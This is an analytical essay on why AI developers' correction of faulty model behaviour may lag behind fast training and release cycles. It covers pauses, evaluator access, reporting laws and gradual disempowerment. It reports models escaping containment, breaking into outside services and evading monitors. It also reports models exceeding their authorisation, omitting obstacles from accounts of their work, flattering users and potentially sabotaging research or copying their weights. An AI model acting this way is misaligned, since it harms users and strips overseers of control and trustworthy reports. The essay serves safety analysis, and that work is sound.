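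OpenAI paused work several times in the second half of 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Brockman said the company had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects to free engineers for security work.

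Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had taken similar steps, halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause came after 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, during the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in software and errors in configuration. OpenAI fixed these and cut the environments off from the live internet before resuming. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

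Eleven days is quick for an overhaul of this kind, and the work made it harder for agents to get out, but it mainly repaired containment. The models' tendency to look for a way out is a separate problem, and the published account of the pause includes no measurement of whether it weakened.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was more directly about disposition. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the model was withheld because it was not good enough at staying within the scope of its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done. An evaluation caught both faults before the model reached customers, so the public did not have to wait for a correction.

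OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. That interval is one of the few published measures of how long a developer takes to replace a model with a faulty disposition, although it also includes work on capabilities. OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. Bloomberg reported that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI said its model had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work.

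According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model is harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and more likely to omit known obstacles when it describes its work. Omitting obstacles resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, it doesn't show whether OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1, but two months were evidently not enough to remove the problem.

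OpenAI has since added checks that should make such decisions more routine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The model is the safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Other safety-critical industries use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to IT之家, the company accepts that its evidence requirements will slow releases.

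### Whether AI can shorten repairs

Repair may become faster if AI systems do more of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general capability.

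The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. The improvement also held on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had worked on. Starting from human researchers' ideas did not improve the results, so a developer could run many repair attempts in parallel without waiting for an experienced researcher to guide each one.

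Working on several benchmarks together is a sensible precaution because Africa and Mani found that training against one fault can strengthen another. The agents shortened repair, but people had already done most of the noticing and diagnosing by identifying the failures and building benchmarks for them. Noticing, diagnosing and deciding to stop took most of OpenAI's 60 days, so even an instant repair would have saved little time.

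Automated repair can also pursue the wrong target if the benchmark misses part of the fault. The results on the unused benchmark and the audits are evidence that this did not happen with the ten failures in the experiment, but a fault that nobody has yet described would have no such benchmark or audits.

### How long outside evaluators get

Outsiders usually start later than the developer and see less. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study the Hugging Face incident, and their analysis appeared on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI had identified its agents' role. According to Fortune, OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the message board's first appearance in May and the decision in June not to stop the evaluation, which are the most informative events for understanding why correction took so long.

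On 16 November, OpenAI moved towards a longer arrangement by signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the safeguards would detect it.

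*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo has a team of six for four months. METR's review of the pace of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks. A developer can release at least one new model in either period, so most customers may already be using a model's successor when the report on it is published. Evaluators who work during training, as Goodfire will, are more likely to find a fault while the developer can still act on it.

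Evaluators' access also affects how quickly problems are found and corrected. Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

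The Hugging Face timeline supports Von Arx's objection. An internal team saw the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still had not grasped its significance. An outsider who could read staff discussions or talk freely to that team might have connected the two. Marks and colleagues' experiment also supports the objection, since the only team that failed had the least access.

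Publication can add further delay. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

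Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a repair has worked. On 22 October, after a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood published the weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Legal deadlines

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

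New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code gives them two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health or property. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the EU's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

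All these deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so they can shorten the time between discovery and disclosure but not the time before discovery. They could give developers a reason not to look hard for incidents, unless the law also requires monitoring. The deadlines are also long compared with how quickly developers make decisions. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, so if a 15-day limit had applied, the company could have resumed training before its report was due.

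Most changes in disposition would not count as incidents under these laws. If a chatbot slowly becomes more flattering, there is no single event to report, even if it harms many people. Its developer could watch the trend for months without missing a reporting deadline.

Courts can act where no reporting rule applies, but they are slower. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court has yet to test these claims, and a judgment could take years.

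### Proposals to slow development together

If companies can't correct problems faster, they could slow development instead. In the formula for accumulated change, c × D/T, doubling the cycle time T has the same effect as halving the correction delay D. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster rival, so several proposals from late 2026 call for companies to slow down together.

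In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised to match it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also lists "pacing the frontier" as a goal. It favours joint action by AI companies, combined with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier, but leaves detailed proposals for later.

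Some of the detail followed around the start of December. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reports that Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve. They also want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each capability threshold in a series. For the first, developers would have to show that they can monitor the model well enough. A few hours earlier, Amodei had presented proposals for legislation on the pace of development.

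The case for common rules rests partly on OpenAI's experience in September. The company says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not tell whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report, describes the thresholds as a way to keep careful companies from being left in a worse commercial position. In the earlier inequality, common rules lower K, the cost of a pause, so pausing is worthwhile at a smaller probability of harm.

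The main gap is enforcement, because OpenAI's text leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. The proposed measure of capability is also difficult to check. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the negative of the average natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower figure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but outsiders can't verify them because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.

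Perplexity also measures capability, and a model's dispositions can change while its capability stays the same. A threshold could delay a more powerful model without slowing the product updates that make an existing one more flattering. Cursor's five-hour training cycle, for example, could continue unchanged below any threshold. The requirement to show that people can monitor a model is more useful here because it applies directly to the correction delay.

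Companies may also slow down for reasons unrelated to incidents. Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. Such a delay gives evaluators more time with the current models, but it shortens correction only if they use that time to look for faults and the company acts on what they find.

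## Which changes can outrun correction

A six-week delay in training is long compared with a five-hour product update but short compared with a lawsuit. Whether people can correct an unwanted change in time depends partly on how many rounds of change happen before they finish correcting it. This number is the correction delay, D, divided by the cycle time, T.

### Cycles before a repair

The cases below are illustrations. Their delays and cycle times are real, except for the invented figure of 18 months, but no single incident combined them in this way.

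| Illustration | Correction delay | Cycle time | Cycles before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live training of a coding agent | 5 days | 5 hours | 24 |
| Turnover among leading models | 5 days | 7 weeks | About 0.1 |
| Legal action against a developer | 18 months | 7 weeks | About 11 |

The first case combines the five days OpenAI took to undo its GPT-4o update with Cursor's fastest training cycle. If every cycle strengthens a fault, it can grow 24 times before the developer removes it. In the second case, the cycle is the median time that a model stays the most capable on the market. A fault that begins at a random moment has about a 10% chance of lasting until another model takes the lead. In the third, about 11 models take the lead in turn before the legal process ends. A court might then order changes to a model that few people still use, when newer models have already inherited its fault.

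The same arithmetic gives the time available for a correction. Suppose a developer can accept an increase of at most 6 flattering replies per 100 weak cover letters, and each cycle adds 0.5. The developer has 12 cycles to act, which is two and a half days if updates come every five hours and 84 weeks if releases come every seven weeks. In general, if h is the largest acceptable change, c is the change per cycle and T is the length of a cycle, the delay before correction has to be shorter than hT/c.

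### What the count leaves out

A single update can do more harm than many smaller ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coding agent with one million users gets 24 updates over five days, and each spreads a fault to another 0.1% of its responses. On average, the fault affects about 1.2% of responses over that period. A chatbot with 500 million users is updated only once, but that update puts a fault in 10% of its responses. If both groups of users are equally active, the chatbot gives about 4,000 times as many faulty responses.

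Some harm also remains after a model is fixed. A rollback restores the model's earlier weights, but it can't recover data an agent has stolen or undo a decision a user made on bad advice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related distinction for whole societies, rating people's current influence separately from the chance that they will lose it for good. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By this standard, a company that hands its purchasing to AI agents is in a better position if it keeps staff who could take the work back.

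The calculation also assumes that someone has the authority to stop the process. A developer can stop its own training run, although OpenAI's on-call team chose not to stop the evaluation that set off an alert in June 2026. Nobody has the same authority over market selection. A regulator can ban a product, but it can't make customers prefer a chatbot that criticises their work.

### Whether training is the safest stage

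An unreleased model has no customers, so even rapid change may do no damage. OpenAI's planned sequence from alarm to shutdown takes just over an hour. At four minutes per step, a training run completes about 15 steps in that time, and in the earlier cover-letter example, 15 steps raised unearned praise from 1% of responses to 82%. Even then, if the model can't reach anything outside the run, the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint and lose only some computing time.

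This works only if tests find the fault and the model is securely contained in the meantime. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that AI agents used inside a company could sabotage its research, copy their own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping them. Some of this could happen during training, too early for a test just before release to prevent it. The essay compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where the law requires strong security long before anyone uses the results.

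The events of July 2026 support part of this argument. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services. A model can be more dangerous in a test than in the finished product, because testers sometimes switch safeguards off to measure what it can do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing evidence that leading models can plan and carry out attacks, especially when their safeguards are weaker.

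OpenAI's escape tests during the September pause show how difficult it is to contain agents. OpenAI's agents moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. An agent that kept trying might still find a harder route.

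Internal use raises a similar problem. OpenAI's governance framework, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers released models, but covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. In August 2026, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever its Astra model used tools, even outside training and testing. Few people use an internal model directly, but if it writes code or training data for its successors, it can pass a fault on to all their users.

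Training is the safest stage for flattery to appear, because flattery can harm only people who receive the answers or are affected by what readers do with them. It may not be the safest stage for a tendency to evade restrictions, because an agent can act on that tendency as soon as it has tools and a way out of its environment.

### Open weights

Because a developer can't recall published weights, the effect of a correction depends on how quickly users switch to the new version. If 10% of the people still running a faulty version replace it each month, half of the original users will still have it after about six and a half months, and 28% after a year. People who want the fault, perhaps because it makes the model easier to misuse, have no reason to switch.

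A correction to ordinary open-source software can also exist without reaching users. During OpenAI's September pause, its agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the fault was a security risk, but no new version had come out.

Open weights can also help with correction. Outside researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission, and users can refuse an update that makes it worse. By contrast, a company can make a closed chatbot more flattering for everyone at once. Developers can't recall open weights once they are released, which matters most for tendencies that some users want to keep or exploit, and less for faults that everyone wants to remove.

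In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes the choice between open and closed models as one of several early decisions that may become hard to reverse.

### The case that fast change is the main danger

Suppose people notice a change once it reaches size m, and then need time R to respond. If the change grows at a steady rate r, which equals c/T, its size at the time of repair is

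m + rR.

Suppose people notice a change once it reaches 5 more flattering replies per 100 weak cover letters (m), and repair it five weeks later (R). If the number rises by 4 a week, it will grow by another 20 before the repair, for a total increase of 25. At 0.08 a week, it will grow by only another 0.4, for a total of 5.4.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies similar reasoning to much larger risks. By the time it is clear that an AI system, or a group of people using AI, is seizing power, it may be too late to respond, and whoever is seizing power will resist attempts to stop it. People can study slower problems as they develop, perhaps with better AI tools, so the essay suggests leaving most of the work on those problems until later.

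The argument assumes that people compare the present with a fixed starting point. If they compare each year only with the year before, they would miss a rise of 0.08 a week, because it adds up to only about 4.2 a year and they notice changes of 5 or more. The number could then rise by about 42 in ten years without their noticing. R might also grow in that time, because people who have come to depend on a system need longer to replace it.

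### How gradual disempowerment would work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their societies without a sudden takeover or a single major advance in AI.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests as well as they do because people influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people. Workers earn about 60% of US national income, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers to fund them and soldiers who will obey orders. Even harmful customs have had limits, because a culture that badly damages its own community tends to lose out to others.

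If AI does most of this work more cheaply, economies and governments will need people less. A firm that insists on close human supervision may lose business to one that doesn't. Employers and students may stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make everyone more dependent on AI even before it can do the work well. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as governments with large oil revenues can be less responsive to theirs. And if machines do the work of police officers and soldiers, there may be nobody in the chain of command who can refuse an order.

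Culture could also change too quickly for people to adapt. Societies took decades to learn about the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, a process Kulveit and colleagues call growing cultural "antibodies". AI systems could produce and test persuasive material much faster, leaving people less time to learn what to resist.

These changes can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits lobbying against limits on it. Replacing lost wages with government benefits can also put more strain on democracy, because people then depend more on a government that is becoming less dependent on them.

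None of this requires an AI system with a bad disposition. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies can drift away from what people want even if every system does what its operator asks. An auditor who tested the systems one at a time would find nothing to fix. There might also be no alarming event, since the economy might grow and public services improve. Kulveit and colleagues call this stage "relative disempowerment", in which people may be richer than before but have less influence. In the worst case, "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer afford basic needs such as land and energy because AI systems outbid them.

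There is still little evidence for the whole process. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites research in which employment fell mainly in occupations where AI replaced people's work, and stayed stable or grew where AI supported their judgement. This fits the first step of the argument but doesn't show any loss of political influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, suggests an intermediate stage in which teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone before AI can replace people entirely. If the AI distorts the values these teams express in their work, their higher productivity can spread the distortion.

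### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a few people becoming extremely powerful is more likely than everyone losing power. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies and other capital, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and the essay finds no convincing reason why they would compete so hard that they lost control. Honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger in advance. The essay's guess is that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

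Ownership would protect most people less than this suggests. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to protect those investments. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, by one of the paper's authors, criticises a common pattern in such replies. Critics expect the state to redistribute wealth when people might lose economic power, and expect culture or democratic institutions to restrain the state when it might stop responding to the public. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but all these systems would depend less on people than before, so they could fail together.

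The essay also questions who future AI systems will serve. Powerful companies and governments will probably build the most capable systems, and their own interests will influence what those systems are aligned to. An AI adviser might therefore protect a ministry's budget or a company's growth at the expense of the people it is supposed to serve. These replies are persuasive about ordinary citizens but less so about presidents and chief executives, who have more power to change their advisers and strong reasons to protect their own positions.

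A separate objection, from Jedlička, is that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that strengthens the trend but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as people's resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers have gone on strike over AI. Countries also differ in how they regulate technology and protect workers, so the same process is unlikely to happen everywhere at once.

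Resistance could bring correction sooner by providing the alarming event that a gradual process otherwise lacks. However, Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking often did not last long. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest harder, so how well protest works as a correction may depend on how early it happens.

The timing of government action is also in dispute. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* calls for a tax on AI use before governments lose their incentive to pass one. Oil-rich countries differ greatly in how they treat their citizens, so the incentive may weaken without disappearing. But a weaker incentive could still lengthen R, the time needed to respond, while *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that better AI tools will shorten it.

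Some changes could also be hard to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice small losses of human control until they had given up their authority. It suggests tracking the same measures over long periods, which would help avoid comparing each year only with the last. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as AI's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws.

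Even good measures may give little warning, because steady progress can have sudden effects. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which smooth improvements in AI gradually reduce the share of human workers under some conditions. Under others, each firm uses only people or only machines, and the human-only firms disappear once machines become cheaper. Suppose human production costs 100 a unit, while machine production costs 110, falling by 2 a month. Human employment doesn't change for five months, then collapses in the sixth. An observer would have to watch costs, not just employment, to see the collapse coming.

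*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* concedes that gradual disempowerment matters most if a rapid loss of control doesn't happen first. It adds that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely. A leader who wants to seize power needs less support if AI systems already do the work of officials and soldiers. Slow change can therefore make fast change more dangerous, even if people could have handled either one separately.

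### How the levels combine

Competition also influences what fast training aims for. Suppose customers like a chatbot best when it praises 60 of every 100 weak cover letters, and each release moves the chatbot 30% of the way from its current number to 60. A developer repairs the chatbot, reducing the number it praises from 50 to 10. The next three releases praise 25, 36 and 43. At nine weeks per release, about four-fifths of the repair is undone in six months. If the developer also lowers the target to 20, the next three releases praise 13, 15 and 17.

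If the training target is wrong, faster training only reaches it sooner. Lo and Zhao prove that agents in their model lose at least 2(f − p)² of growth per generation, where f is the share that act in a certain way and p is the best share. If the target is wrong by 0.1, agents that reach it lose at least 0.02 in every generation, however quickly they got there.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how changes might outrun correction in a market with about 20 leading developers and hundreds of firms adapting their models. To win customers, sellers make their products slightly more addictive and flattering. They spend less on truthfulness as customers care less about it, and developers do less research into harms because the results make them look bad. People also adopt beliefs that justify how they use AI. Any one firm could repair its model within days, but its competitors, customers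 and sales team would still favour the old behaviour.

Fast changes can also affect slower processes. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a hostile, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online and journalists wrote about them, so descriptions of Sydney entered the training data of later models. Microsoft could change Bing Chat but could not remove those descriptions from the web. Kulveit and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B readily adopted the character after a few lines of prompting.

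Products can change customers' tastes as well. Jedlička expects some people to become attached to AI companions and defend them, as many users defended GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it. Others may react against AI because they feel it threatens their independence. Attachment would make a flattering disposition harder to remove from the market, while a reaction against AI would create demand for something different.

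### What each remedy changes

The remedies differ in which part of the problem they address.

| Change | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter delay | Constant monitoring and a rule to pause when in doubt | Computing power and false alarms |
| Longer cycles | Fewer updates or a joint slowdown | Improvements and repairs arrive later |
| Smaller steps | Small training runs before a large one | Slower progress, and each change is harder to notice |
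| Better targets | Rewards or taxes that discourage the fault | Lost revenue and attempts to evade the rules |
| Easier reversal | Saved checkpoints and trained human staff | Paying for capacity that may never be needed |

Shortening the delay is most useful when cycles are short, because each hour saved prevents more rounds of change. But it can be expensive. Monitoring takes computing power, and OpenAI reports that stricter security for its research caused "great cost and delays", with many workloads involving Astra still on hold in August 2026. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first so that the pause would delay repairs less than other research.

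Longer cycles help only if developers don't put more change into each one. If a developer combines 24 small updates into one, the cycle length and the change per cycle both increase 24-fold, so c/T stays the same. The longer interval still allows more thorough testing before release. But a developer that slows down alone may fall behind others. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the company also had to prepare for similar advances elsewhere.

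Smaller steps limit how much can go wrong before the next test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI postponed its largest reinforcement learning run and did smaller ones first, to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Smaller runs can't reveal a tendency that appears only in a larger run or a more capable model. Small changes are also easier to miss, so developers need to compare each version with a fixed earlier one as well as the previous one.

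Better targets are the only remedy in the table that weakens the pressure itself. A developer can stop rewarding flattery, but if flattery attracts customers, the developer loses business to its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and progressive taxes on AI revenue, which could pay for human participation in important work. They acknowledge that such rules often require giving up something valuable. The more valuable it is, the harder companies will try to get around the rules, and countries without similar rules may become richer and more powerful.

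Shared rules reduce that problem, which is one reason companies ask for them. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and for state laws until Congress acts. Like the capability thresholds that Altman and Brockman proposed, these requirements would do little to stop a chatbot from becoming more flattering.

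Mistakes do less harm when they are easier to reverse, even if nobody can predict them. Saving checkpoints takes few resources compared with training a model, but it helps only while the developer still controls every copy. Reversing a society's dependence on AI is harder. A company can switch off an agent in a day but may need years to train people to do the agent's work, so it has to keep enough skilled staff before it knows whether it will need them.
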